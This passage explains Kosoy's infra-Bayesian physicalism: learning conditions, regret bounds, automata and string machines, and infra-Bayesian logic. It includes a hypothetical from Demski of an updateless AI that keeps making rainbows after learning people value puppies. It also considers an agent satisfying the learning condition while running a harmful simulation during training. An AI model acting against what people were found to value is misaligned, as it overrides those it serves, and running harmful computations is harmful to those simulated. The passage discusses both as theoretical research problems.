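- The Learner sends these commands, reads the reports, and writes a program for the Controller. It is the learning algorithm that the definition evaluates.
- The Controller is a second universal computer, connected to the agent's sensors and motors. It runs the Learner's program in the world.

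In the training phase, the Learner works with the Simulator and receives no observations from outside. In the deployment phase, the Controller runs the finished program. For the robot, this program could be "take the road" or "take the bridge only if the wind is below a certain speed". The agent can therefore still react to what it observes after the Learner has stopped working.

The length of the training phase is the computational time, τ. More generally, τ could be any parameter that controls how much the agent can compute. Each value of τ gives a different version of the agent, with its own training and deployment, and the definition adds up the losses of all these versions.

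For one value of τ, a policy specifies what the Learner does after every possible history of commands and reports. The policy may include random choices. A metapolicy specifies a policy for every τ.

### Beliefs about programs and beliefs about the world

The agent has a class H of hypotheses about mathematics. Each hypothesis Θ in H is an ultradistribution on Γ. For example, Θ might specify that a tenth of the robot's bridge simulations end in a collapse, but not which ones.

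The agent also has a physical prior, ξ, which describes what the world would be like in each computational universe. For a universe y, ξ(y) is an ultradistribution over sets of universes, where each set contains the universes consistent with the physical world. In the earlier example, someone tosses a coin and displays Q's output if it lands heads. If Q outputs 1 in y, then ξ(y) gives probability 0.5 to the set of universes where Q outputs 1 (the lit screen) and 0.5 to all of Γ (the dark screen). The agent has to learn which Θ to use, but ξ stays fixed.

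Kosoy suggests building ξ from short programs, as in Solomonoff's prior. Each program decides whether the world leaves a universe y′ open when y is the true one. It can look up any program's output in both universes, and it can use random bits and bits that Murphy chooses. It may exclude y′ only if it has found a program whose outputs in y and y′ differ, so it can never exclude the true universe. If the screen is lit, the program looks up Q's output in both universes and excludes y′ if the outputs differ. If the screen is dark, it looks up no outputs, so it excludes no universe.

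Θ and ξ must also fit together, meaning that if we change the universes by any rule and delete the pairs that no longer match, the result must still be compatible with Θ. Suppose Θ gives each output of Q a probability of exactly 0.5, and we make every output 0. The mass of 0.5 already on output 0 stays there. Half of the mass on output 1 belongs to the dark screen, so another 0.25 moves to output 0. Output 0 now has a mass of 0.75, which Θ doesn't allow.

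The agent therefore has to enlarge Θ, and Kosoy notes that there is always a unique smallest enlargement that works. Here, the enlargement adds one contribution with 0.75 on output 0 and 0 on output 1, and another with these values swapped. If the agent loses 10 when Q outputs 0, its expected loss is then 7.5 instead of 5. So the physical prior limits how precise the agent's beliefs about mathematics can be.

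### The learning condition

Let J be the joint belief that combines Θ with ξ. To evaluate a policy π at computational time τ, we suppose that the Learner followed the agent's metapolicy μ at all smaller values of τ, and that the agent now acts in the world as it would if the Learner followed π. As usual, supposing something means discarding the mass inconsistent with it, without rescaling the rest. Let L_τ(π) be the largest expected loss under what remains of J, with losses measured from 0 to 1.

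The metapolicy μ satisfies the learning condition for Θ if, for every N,

Σ S_τ(μ) ≤ Σ [min_π L_τ(π) + e_τ × ε(Θ, N)],

where both sums run over τ from 0 to N − 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

- S_τ(μ) is the loss that the condition charges to the agent. It is the smallest value of L_τ(π) + d(π, μ_τ) over all policies π, where μ_τ is the agent's own policy at τ. The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of histories, however the Simulator responds.
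- min_π L_τ(π) is the loss of the best policy for somebody who already knew that Θ was true. That person would still have to run programs to find out anything that Θ leaves open.
- e_τ is the greatest probability, under J, that the agent exists at τ and followed μ until then. It counts as existing if the physical world rules out at least one policy for it. A universe that contains only a motionless rock rules out none.
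- ε(Θ, N) is the regret bound, which goes to 0 as N grows.

The agent's total loss may exceed that of the best policies for Θ, but the average excess per unit of computational time must shrink toward zero. The permitted excess is also proportional to the chance that the agent exists.

Suppose N is 10,000, ε is 0.01 and the agent certainly exists. The total excess loss can be at most 100, so the agent could do as badly as possible in 100 versions if it matched the best policy in the other 9,900. If the agent exists with probability 0.2, the limit falls to 20. Without the factor e_τ, the limit would stay at 100, and the agent could have an average excess loss of 0.05 whenever it existed. Kosoy wants regret to be low even given that the agent exists.

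The condition compares policies separately at each τ, with the agent's behavior at smaller τ held fixed. It therefore doesn't account for how a choice at one computational time might affect later ones. Kosoy chose this so that she wouldn't have to deal with traps in computational time as well as in the physical world.

### Why the Learner has to choose programs at random

For the robot, let F(1) to F(1,000,000) be simulations of the bridge under different combinations of wind and load. F(i) prints 1 if the bridge collapses and 0 if it holds. The real crossing will match one of these combinations, picked at random. A collapse has a loss of 1, and taking the road always has a loss of 0.3. The agent has two hypotheses, neither of which says which simulations print 1:

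- Under LOW, exactly 100,000 of the simulations print 1. The bridge has an expected loss of 0.1, so it is the better route.
- Under HIGH, exactly 500,000 print 1. The bridge has an expected loss of 0.5, so the road is better.

Suppose the Learner has time for 1,000 simulations and always runs F(1) to F(1,000). Under either hypothesis, Murphy can pick a universe in which all of these print 0 and the collapses are elsewhere. The Learner gets the same reports in both cases, so it can't tell the hypotheses apart. If it then picks the bridge with probability q, its excess loss is 0.2q under HIGH and 0.2(1 − q) under LOW, and at least one of these is 0.1 or more.

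Choosing each simulation based on earlier results doesn't help if the rule is deterministic, because Murphy knows the rule. Under either hypothesis, Murphy can produce reports with 100,000 ones and 500,000 zeros. The Learner might therefore need 600,001 runs to be sure of telling LOW from HIGH.

Now suppose the Learner picks 1,000 different simulations at random and chooses the bridge if fewer than 300 of them print 1. Murphy still picks the universe, but not the sample. The expected number of ones is 100 under LOW and 500 under HIGH. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, puts the chance of picking the wrong route below 10^−34 in both cases.

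This argument requires the sample to be random under ξ. The Learner's program outputs only probabilities, so something in the physical world has to make the draws. If ξ did not constrain the draws, Murphy could choose them too.

Random choices also cause a problem when the universe contains many copies of the agent. Suppose the Learner writes a faulty program with probability one in a million, and the universe runs ten million independent copies of the Learner. About ten copies will write the faulty program, so if the loss is 1 whenever any copy does, the true expected loss is above 0.9999. This is why S_τ(μ) contains a distance. A policy that never writes the faulty program is only 0.000001 away from the Learner's policy, so the condition assigns the agent a loss at most 0.000001 higher than that policy's.

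Because the condition is this forgiving, it can greatly understate an agent's loss. Suppose a predictor fills a closed box with money only if the agent's probability of leaving an open box alone is exactly 1, and the loss is 1 if the closed box is empty. An agent that leaves the open box alone with probability 0.999 always finds the closed box empty, so its true loss is 1, but the condition counts a loss of only 0.001. Kosoy expects better results when the predictor's response changes gradually with the agent's probabilities. If the predictor filled the box with probability 0.999 for this agent, the true expected loss would also be 0.001. For such predictors, she suspects that agents satisfying the condition will eventually act as functional decision theory recommends, but she hasn't proved it.

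### Side effects, trust and programs that never halt

To evaluate a policy, the condition changes how the agent acts in the world, but it doesn't count the effects of running programs on the Simulator. It therefore omits both the damage that hostile code might do and the harm of running a program that is bad in itself, such as the simulation H. An agent that counted these harms usually couldn't experiment as freely as learning requires, so Kosoy leaves them out.

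She gives some reasons not to worry too much. During training, nothing inside the agent receives observations from the world, so a hostile program there would arguably have trouble learning how to attack it. During deployment, the condition does account for which algorithm the Controller runs. Designers could also give the agent actions that let it modify itself to be safer, though this would probably require a carefully chosen prior.

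The argument about training helps with hostile programs but not with H. If running H is bad because somebody suffers in the simulation, isolating the computer doesn't prevent the suffering. An agent whose loss depends on whether the universe runs H could therefore satisfy the learning condition while running H many times during training.

The condition also assumes that the Simulator's reports are accurate. It applies a policy only to copies of the Learner connected to the real Simulator and Controller, so copies that a prankster runs on made-up reports don't count, as with the fair rule for false memories. Kosoy further assumes that the Simulator can run any program, and that every program that halts will run quickly once τ is large enough. She hasn't stated these assumptions formally, but they matter because if the Simulator had a fixed amount of memory, the Learner couldn't learn some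 facts however long the training lasted.

The regret bound ε(Θ, N) can shrink at different rates for different hypotheses. Kosoy thinks it should depend on the length of Θ's description and on how long the programs that test Θ would take to run if Θ were true. For example, the condition would guarantee little about the digit that P prints until the agent had enough computation time to run P.

The standard guarantees nothing about programs that never halt, such as T, which searches forever for a fraction whose square is 2. The agent can refute the hypothesis that T prints 1 within a million steps by running T for that long. But no amount of running can refute the hypothesis that T eventually prints 1, because it has no time limit, so ε never has to shrink. This makes the standard weaker than logical induction, in which the probability of "T never halts" tends to 1.

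Whether the world runs a program is a separate question that depends on ξ. Kosoy argues that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. Suppose a lamp flashes 20 times, and the colors match the outputs of 20 programs that each print 0 or 1. If those outputs look like coin tosses, the chance of a coincidence is about one in a million, so the agent can be fairly sure that something is running the programs. If only ten of the colors match, this lamp probably doesn't display the outputs, but a machine in another building might still be running all 20 programs. An agent therefore has to rely on its prior to be sure that nobody is running H.

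### Repeated bets on a logical coin

A physicalist agent is updateless about the physical world: it chooses its policy using the beliefs it had before it observed anything. The standard test of updatelessness is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after the coin has landed tails, when paying only loses it $100.

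In logical counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses whether a digit of pi is even or odd instead of a coin flip. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski imagines that the predictor returns every week forever and always uses the same digit. An agent that is updateless about mathematics makes the same calculation each time, so it pays every week. But by the hundredth week, many people would feel foolish giving up money for the sake of a world where a digit of pi is different.

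Kosoy claims that an agent that satisfies the learning condition will refuse to pay if the predictor uses the same digit at every computational time, but will pay if it uses a new digit each time. She gives no proof, but the condition suggests why. If the digit is odd and the predictor keeps using it, the hypothesis "this digit is odd" is true and short. Under this hypothesis, paying costs the agent $100 every time and gains it nothing, so the best policy is to refuse. The agent's average loss must approach that policy's loss, so the agent must refuse at nearly every τ.

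If the digit is always new, a hypothesis that lists whether each of the first N digits is odd or even needs about N bits. The agent can't be expected to learn it by time N, so ε can still be large. A much shorter hypothesis is that each digit has a chance between 0.4 and 0.6 of being even. Under this hypothesis, paying is worth at least 0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $100 = $3,940 each time, so the best policy is to pay. Kosoy still needs to define what makes a digit new, which isn't obvious when one short program can print all the digits.

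Demski describes a similar compromise, which he calls eventual learning. The agent acts on beliefs that lag behind its observations but eventually include each of them. For example, in week t it might use only what it saw in the first t/10 weeks. If the predictor reveals one coin in week 1 and keeps using it, the agent pays a total of $900 over nine weeks and then stops. If the predictor uses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its beliefs never include the current coin. Demski doesn't fully endorse this rule. He uses it to show that being updateless can prevent an agent from learning.

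Demski's concern also covers the physical world. Suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of 0.5 to a world where lizards richly reward anyone who would refuse these offers on Earth. An updateless agent then refuses on Earth, however much evidence it has that the lizards don't exist. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a commenter objected that worlds that reward opposite choices might cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he didn't expect everything to cancel. Kosoy's condition doesn't remove this problem, because ξ stays fixed. Her agent would keep paying a predictor that reused an ordinary coin forever, and it would keep trying to please the lizards if ξ gave them enough weight.

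Another commenter, cousin_it, questioned whether an agent needs to abandon its prior. Suppose opening one envelope gains $100 and opening another loses $10,000, and a long computation determines which is which. An updateless agent runs the computation and opens the right envelope if it has enough time. Otherwise it opens neither, because a random choice would lose $4,950 on average.

Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 0.5 to people valuing puppies and 0.5 to people valuing rainbows, and will find out which is true before it acts. Making puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and making rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Demski calls a hypothesis a "nosy neighbor" if it also assigns value to what the AI would do if the other hypothesis were true.

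| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

If its prior includes nosy-neighbor hypotheses, the updateless AI makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies. It isn't clear how often such hypotheses would arise in practice, but Demski argues that they are hard to exclude from a broad prior.

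A third objection in the discussion was that there is no general solution, because no agent can both update on a fact and ignore it. Demski answered that an agent facing many decisions can update for some and not for others. Kosoy's proposal does this by letting the agent learn about mathematics while staying updateless about the physical world.

She acknowledges that her treatment of side effects and random choices also departs from a strictly updateless view. She defends this with a principle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these decision theories, that a decision problem is fair if its outcome depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides.

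### The regret bounds proved by 2026

The infra-Bayesian regret bounds proved so far are for agents that act and observe but don't have to run programs to find out what their hypotheses imply. The simplest setting is a robust bandit. In each round, the agent picks an option, called an arm, and Murphy picks the outcome's distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows. After T rounds, the regret is T times the reward that the best arm guarantees, minus the agent's expected total reward.

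For example, suppose an arm is a number x from −1 to 1, and the outcome is a point (y_1, y_2) in a disk of radius 1. The true hypothesis only requires the average of y_1 + y_2 to equal x, and the reward is y_1. The arm x = 0 guarantees an average reward of about −0.71, and x = 1 guarantees 0, the best possible guarantee. An agent that doesn't know the rule has to learn enough about it to earn nearly 0 per round, but it doesn't have to predict Murphy's choices.

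In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy gave the first regret bounds for a large class of problems like this, and they grow with √T. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear, so for a 20-dimensional class a factor of 400 becomes 20.

Their √T bound for environments with few states is roughly H√(S³AT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and T the number of episodes. The earlier bound was roughly H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which grows more slowly with S. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, the new bound is better only after about a billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

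None of these results came with an efficient algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives one for the linear case in which both the arms and the outcomes form balls, as in the example. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen. It plays the arm that looks best in the worst case, treating outcomes outside the ellipsoid as less of a threat. If the average outcome falls far enough outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again.

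Their first version played each arm for a fixed block of about T^(2/3) rounds, and its regret grew as T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, reduced the regret to √T, up to logarithmic factors. The new version ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough, so it needs only about log T blocks. Each block adds about √T to the regret, and the remaining errors add about 1/√T per round.

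Kosoy and Pathak also explain that an impractical algorithm can have vanishing average regret. A learner that needs exponentially many steps can delay its long calculations until so many rounds have passed that the calculations are short by comparison. Its average regret still goes to zero, but only after an extremely long time. They therefore require regret to grow no faster than T raised to a fixed power below 1, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Kosoy's learning condition only requires ε(Θ, N) to vanish, so an impractically slow Learner might satisfy it. To exclude such Learners, she would have to specify how fast ε must shrink.

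In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In experiments, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and it doesn't choose programs to run.

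None of these results covers the learning condition. A bandit algorithm sees the outcome of each choice before it makes the next one, but the Learner gets no feedback from the world during training and must infer from its simulations how its program will perform. A proof would also have to combine hypotheses about Γ with the physical prior and allow for the agent's own program being on the list. In the funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists metacognitive agents among her group's main research areas and hopes that they will explain logical uncertainty.

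An efficient Learner may also be hard to find. Kosoy and Pathak prove that their problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. Finding the best arm is then hard even when the true hypothesis is known. A simplex is the natural shape for a physicalist agent because the programs on its list have finitely many possible outputs, and a simplex can represent all the probability distributions over them. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. An efficient Learner would therefore need hypotheses with special structure that makes both tasks manageable.

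## Hypotheses that an agent with limited computing power could use

The examples so far involve only a few programs, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly as programs are added. For n programs that each print 0 or 1, there are 2^n computational universes and 2^(2^n) sets of universes that the bridge transform might attach to a physical state. Applying the transform's definition directly also requires checking every rule that maps each universe to a universe, and there are N^N such rules for N universes.

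| Programs | Universes | Sets of universes | Rules to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 16,777,216 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | about 3.5 × 10^3082 |

No computer could apply the definition directly to ten programs, but shortcuts exist in special cases. For one program, the greatest weight on "not run" is the overlap of two predictions, which can be computed in one pass through the physical states. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* also gives an explicit formula for hypotheses translated from the ordinary theory, where an environment responds to the agent's actions. For these hypotheses, the largest set attached to a physical state consists of every universe that the hypothesis allows together with that state.

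The discussion at the end of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* leaves open how much computation the transform requires in general, and no later work seems to have settled the question. The revised theory in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still has this problem, because its condition on hypotheses also involves every rule.

A hypothesis can be hard to use even before the agent applies the transform. Suppose a hypothesis requires only that the outputs of 300 programs satisfy some logical formula. If no assignment of outputs satisfies the formula, the hypothesis contains only the contribution with zero mass and has no influence on the agent. To find out whether the hypothesis has any influence, the agent has to decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. So there is probably no fast method that works for every hypothesis with a short description, and the agent needs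 a more restricted language for hypotheses.

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a language for these hypotheses should give simple hypotheses more weight, be rich enough to describe the real world, make it feasible to find a good policy for each hypothesis, and allow an efficient learning algorithm with a good regret bound when there are no traps. One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds environments from independent parts and from processes on different time scales. An agent can compute the best policy for such an environment in time polynomial in the length of its description. But this candidate has no regret bounds or infra-Bayesian version yet, and it describes environments rather than the outputs of programs.

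### Learning an automaton by running programs

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time. Kosoy suggests automata as hypotheses about programs because efficient algorithms can learn them from two types of query:

- The learner picks an input and sees the unknown automaton's output.
- The learner proposes an automaton and, if it is wrong, receives an input on which it fails.

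Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that the number of queries needed is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

For example, let D be a slow program that takes a string of 0s and 1s. Unknown to the agent, D prints 1 if the string is a binary number divisible by 3, and 0 otherwise. D treats the empty string as zero. The agent runs D on the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11, and gets 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Only one automaton with two states fits these results. It prints 1 if the string contains an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

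The agent now uses this automaton to predict D's outputs. It is right about 100, the number four, but for 101, the number five, it predicts 1 and D prints 0. This failed prediction is the counterexample. The automaton was in the same state after reading 1 as after reading 10. But if we add a 1 to each string, we get 11 and 101, for which D prints different outputs. The agent therefore needs a third state. Five more runs, on 01, 100, 111, 1001 and 1011, determine all the transitions:

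| State | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 1 | A | B |
| B | 0 | C | A |
| C | 0 | B | C |

The states correspond to the remainders 0, 1 and 2 after division by 3. After 11 runs in total, the agent can predict D's output for a number with a million binary digits in a million steps, however slow D is.

The agent can't be sure that an automaton it proposes is right, but it can limit its mistakes. Each failed prediction reveals at least one new state, so an agent learning an automaton with m states proposes at most m − 1 wrong automata. The agent can also test each proposal on random inputs. An automaton that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 such tests.

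Kosoy would like to use this method for planning. The agent would propose an automaton that simplifies its prior about the world enough to make planning feasible, then check how well the resulting plan does under the full prior. If the plan did worse than expected, the agent would have to derive a counterexample from that result, namely a specific wrong prediction about a program. The agent would also have to sample efficiently from its prior. Whether any method can do both is an open question.

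This kind of learning requires restricting the class of programs. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, study learners that must eventually settle on a correct description of a computable function. Inputs and outputs alone are not enough to learn the whole class of such functions, but limits on computational complexity can make learning possible.

Automata can also be too large to learn. Suppose a program prints 1 if a number is divisible by each of the ten primes from 3 to 31. Ten automata, one for each prime, can check this with 158 states in total. A single automaton has to keep track of all ten remainders, which takes about 100 billion states. Being able to learn it with a number of queries polynomial in the number of states is then of little use to the agent, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

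### String machines

Kosoy's string machines are a language for building large automata out of small parts called transducers, which read an input and produce an output as they go. A string machine connects the outputs of some transducers to the inputs of others, so it can run the ten divisibility tests one after another without building the automaton with 100 billion states.

A short description doesn't guarantee a short running time. A transducer can store a piece of output and double it with every symbol it reads, so an input of 30 symbols can produce about a billion copies. The forum version of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* notes that the original framework had no natural guarantee against such growth.

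Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, add a measure of size called degree and limit how much each step can add to the output. For transducers with finitely many output states, they prove under a mild condition that the size of the output is at most linear in the sizes of the inputs. In a fixed machine, the total amount the transducers read is then also at most linear in the size of the machine's input. This bounds the running time if we know how long each transducer takes to process its input.

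Growth can still come from adding transducers. In a chain of 1,024 transducers that each double their input, the final output is 2^1024 times as long as the original input. If only ten of them double it and the others leave its length unchanged, the factor is 2^10 = 1,024. Çataltepe and Kosoy prove a general version of this. For a chain of N transducers, the total amount of reading is polynomial in N if three conditions hold:

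- Each transducer adds at most a polynomial amount of new material.
- There is a fixed limit on the factor by which any transducer multiplies what it receives.
- At most about log N transducers multiply it at all.

A string machine can also build another string machine and run it, using a component called a meta-vertex. Çataltepe and Kosoy use this to recognize palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. Each letter of the alphabet has a three-state transducer that deletes the first letter of a word if it is that letter, and otherwise outputs an error mark. Another transducer reads the word and, for each letter, adds that letter's transducer to the front of a chain. The meta-vertex then runs the chain on the same word. For "abba", the chain deletes a, b, b and a, leaving nothing. For "abab", the first transducer in the chain deletes only b, so it outputs the error mark when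 it reads a.

An ordinary automaton can't recognize palindromes of every length. Even for 40-letter words from a two-letter alphabet, it would need a separate state for each possible sequence of the first 20 letters, which is more than a million states. Çataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that without a meta-vertex, string machines with finitely many states recognize only the languages that ordinary automata can, but they only sketch a proof.

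They also don't have a measure of description length that limits the running time of machines that build other machines, and their results don't cover string machines that use randomness. There is no algorithm yet for learning string machines. Kosoy wants one whose number of queries depends on the length of the machine's description instead of its number of states.

### A logic whose statements are sets of probabilities

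Infra-Bayesian logic describes hypotheses with formulas, so a prior could give shorter formulas more weight. A formula with a variable picks out a set of contributions, rather than the set of things for which it is true, as in ordinary logic. "And" means the intersection of two sets, while "or" combines two sets and adds every mixture of their members.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* gives the example of a system with two states, A and B. At each step it should switch to the other state, but it fails with an unknown probability of at most 1/3. When the system is in A, the formula for the next state is "certainly B, or B with probability 2/3". Since "or" includes mixtures, this short formula covers every probability of B from 2/3 to 1. If the system starts in A, the probability that it is in B after one step is at least 2/3. The probability that it is back in A after two steps is at least 4/9, and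 the probability that it is in B after three is at least 8/27. These ranges keep widening because the agent sees nothing that would narrow them.

Some familiar laws of logic fail, including the distributive law. Let "fair" mean that Q prints 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The formula "fair and (0 or 1)" is the same as "fair", since "0 or 1" allows every contribution. But "(fair and 0) or (fair and 1)" contains only contributions with a total mass of at most 1/2, because each conjunction discards half the mass. A loss of 10 in every case has an expectation of 10 under the first formula and 5 under the second. An agent therefore can't rearrange formulas as freely as a program for ordinary logic can.

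Kosoy originally wanted a higher-order version of the logic, which also has formulas about formulas. That version still has no working semantics, meaning a definition of what all its formulas stand for. The semantics should make every operation continuous, but "and" is not continuous on infinite sets. Suppose one formula puts a dial at exactly 0 and another puts it at exactly 1/n. They contradict each other for every n, so their conjunction contains only zero mass. But as n grows, the second formula approaches the first, and in the limit both put the dial at 0, so their conjunction allows full mass.

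Using only programs with finitely many outputs doesn't solve this problem, because a formula about formulas refers to sets of contributions, and there are infinitely many of these sets even for the two outputs of Q. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* tries several alternative definitions, and all of them fail. It is unclear whether the obstacle is a technicality or something deeper. The first-order version, which has no formulas about formulas, works on finite sets and can describe the system with states A and B.

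A simpler version might also be fast to use. In ordinary propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, deciding whether a list of statements is consistent is NP-hard. Kosoy conjectures that it takes polynomial time in infra-Bayesian propositional logic if linear equations define the sets of probabilities. As evidence, she considers a related logic in which statements stand for subspaces of a vector space. If a and b are two different lines through the origin of a plane, "a and b" is a point and "a or b" is the whole plane. The dimensions of a and b add up to the same total as the dimensions of "a and b" and "a or b" (1 + 1 = 0 + 2). Every consistent list of statements gives a solution to a set of such equations and some linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. Kosoy has only a partial argument for the converse, that every solution comes from a consistent list.

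### Machines that compare two universes

The physical prior ξ in Kosoy's learning condition is another source of short descriptions. Its machines have two oracles, one for the true universe y and one for a candidate y′, and can rule out y′ only after a query that the two oracles answer differently.

For 100 programs that each have two possible outputs, there are 2^(2^100) possible sets of universes. A few lines of code can still describe one of these sets by deciding whether any given universe belongs to it.

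Even with the rule about disagreement, a machine can describe an impossible world. Suppose a machine looks up Q in y. If it finds a 1, it rules out every y′ in which Q prints 0. If it finds a 0, it rules out nothing. Someone might intend this machine to describe a lamp that turns on exactly when Q prints 1. But anyone who knows how the lamp works can also learn Q's output from a dark lamp, so the world shouldn't leave the output open when Q prints 0.

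This mistake violates Kosoy's coherence condition, which requires that if the world can leave both outputs open when Q prints 0, it can also do so when Q prints 1. As with Θ, the remedy is the smallest enlargement that satisfies the condition, which here also lets Murphy leave both outputs open when Q prints 1. If the agent loses 10 when the world leaves Q's output open, its expected loss when Q prints 1 rises from 0 to 10. A machine that always compares Q's output in both universes describes the lamp correctly and needs no enlargement.

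The sketch gives the agent concise hypotheses but no feasible way to use them. It puts no time limit on the machines, and it includes no method for finding the enlargement or computing expected losses without going through all the universes.

### Infinitely many programs

The two-oracle machines can query any program, whereas the original theory assumes a finite list of programs. Kosoy and Appel called the finite list a simplification that they planned to drop. Kosoy later found that treating Γ as an ordinary topological space causes problems in defining the bridge transform. In January 2023 she proposed adding more structure, which she calls a profinite field space.

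A profinite field space is a possibly infinite list of variables, each with finitely many values. For Γ, the variables are programs and the values are their outputs. A mapping between two such spaces must meet two conditions:

- Each new variable depends on only finitely many old ones.
- Each old variable affects only finitely many new ones.

For an infinite list of programs that each print 0 or 1, the rule "swap 0 and 1 in every output" meets both conditions, because each new output depends on one old output and each old output affects one new output. The rule "replace every output with the first program's output" is continuous and meets the first condition, but it breaks the second because the first program's output affects infinitely many new outputs. The bridge transform would presumably test only rules that meet both conditions. Every rule for a finite list meets both, so the original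 definition would stay the same in that case.

The proposal doesn't include a proof that the main properties of the bridge transform would still hold. It also wouldn't make the transform easier to compute, since an agent would still have to work with a finite part of the list or find a pattern that covers all of it.

### Using one mathematical fact to learn others

A regret bound for an agent that runs programs must set a reasonable standard. Suppose a lamp's color will show program Q's output in an hour, and the agent gains 1 for betting on the right color, loses 1 for betting on the wrong one and gets 0 for not betting. If the standard is based on never knowing Q's output, the best guarantee is 0, and an agent that never bets meets it. If the standard is based on knowing every program's output, the agent fails whenever Q takes more than an hour to run, however well the agent reasons. Kosoy's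 standard for metacognitive agents lies between these and requires the agent to run Q and bet correctly if an hour is enough time.

Under a more ambitious standard, the agent would also have to get better at learning. After studying D, it might notice that many related programs also test for divisibility. If it started with a million equally likely automata for each new program, it would need about 20 bits of evidence to identify the right one, but only about 7 bits once it had learned that only divisors up to 100 occur. Kosoy calls this recursive metalearning and presented a formal definition in a 2023 talk.

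The definition pairs each hypothesis with a prior over more detailed hypotheses. If the first hypothesis is true, the agent should use this prior for further learning. In the example, the hypothesis is that these programs test for divisibility, and the prior is spread over the possible divisors. The agent may have only the text of a program that computes this prior, as with a quoted prior. Kosoy therefore constructs a metahypothesis, which amounts to the claim that whatever belief the text expresses is correct.

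This is circular, because the text's content can depend on the outputs that the belief is about. Suppose the text gives Q a probability of 0.8 of printing 1 in universes where Q prints 0, and 0.4 in universes where Q prints 1. If t is the agent's probability of a 1, the text gives 0.8(1 − t) + 0.4t on average. This equals t when t = 4/7, so the metahypothesis assigns Q a probability of 4/7 of printing 1. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such solution. If there are several, they form a closed convex set and the metahypothesis includes them all.

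An agent is recursively metalearning if it has a good regret bound for its class of hypotheses, and the class also contains the metahypothesis of each member, with a complexity that isn't too large compared to the original's. For example, a metahypothesis's complexity might be at most the square of the original's, so a hypothesis with complexity 100 would have a metahypothesis with complexity at most 10,000. The regret bound would then limit how long the agent takes to learn to use the metahypothesis.

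Kosoy doesn't give a class that meets these requirements and has an efficient learning algorithm. Small automata may not be enough, since the class has to describe priors over its own members. She also suspects that there are always more patterns in mathematics for such an agent to find. She conjectures, roughly, that every true hypothesis in a natural class has a more detailed true version that the agent couldn't obtain by adding finitely many observations to the original. She considers this very probable but hasn't proved it.

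### Planning around traps

Kosoy's simplified model of traps applies the same idea to decisions in the physical world. It assumes that the agent can easily calculate what its prior predicts after any history, even if finding the best plan is too hard. The agent treats these predictions as the outputs of a program and looks for patterns in them.

Suppose a robot explores a mine with white, red, gray and black tunnels. White tunnels are safe, and one of the other colors marks tunnels with shafts that would destroy the robot. The prior gives each of these three colors a probability of 1/3 of being the dangerous one. Updating these probabilities takes a few multiplications. But if at each of 20 steps the robot chooses one of the four colors and then makes one of two observations, there are 8^20 possible histories (about 10^18), too many to check one by one.

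The agent has two algorithms:

- The metalearning algorithm runs simulations based on the prior and learns a simpler description of the environment. In this case, it learns that the robot suffers no permanent loss if it enters only white tunnels. Simulated accidents do no damage, so the algorithm can explore freely.
- The metacontrol algorithm finds a good policy for this simpler description. In the mine, it can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find out which white tunnels contain ore.

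In the simplest version, the metalearning algorithm finishes before the robot enters the mine. More realistically, both algorithms run at the same time, and the simulations start from what the robot has already seen. If it passes a red tunnel and sees a wrecked machine at the bottom of a shaft, the prior then implies that gray and black tunnels are safe. New simulations reveal this, and the robot can start exploring those tunnels. Kosoy calls this an opportunistic guarantee, meaning that the agent can take advantage of a useful simplification whenever its current beliefs allow one.

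The model avoids the NP-hard problem of finding the best plan by solving a simpler one. The robot might miss a better plan that takes a small risk in a gray tunnel, and its safety depends on whether the prior is right about white tunnels.

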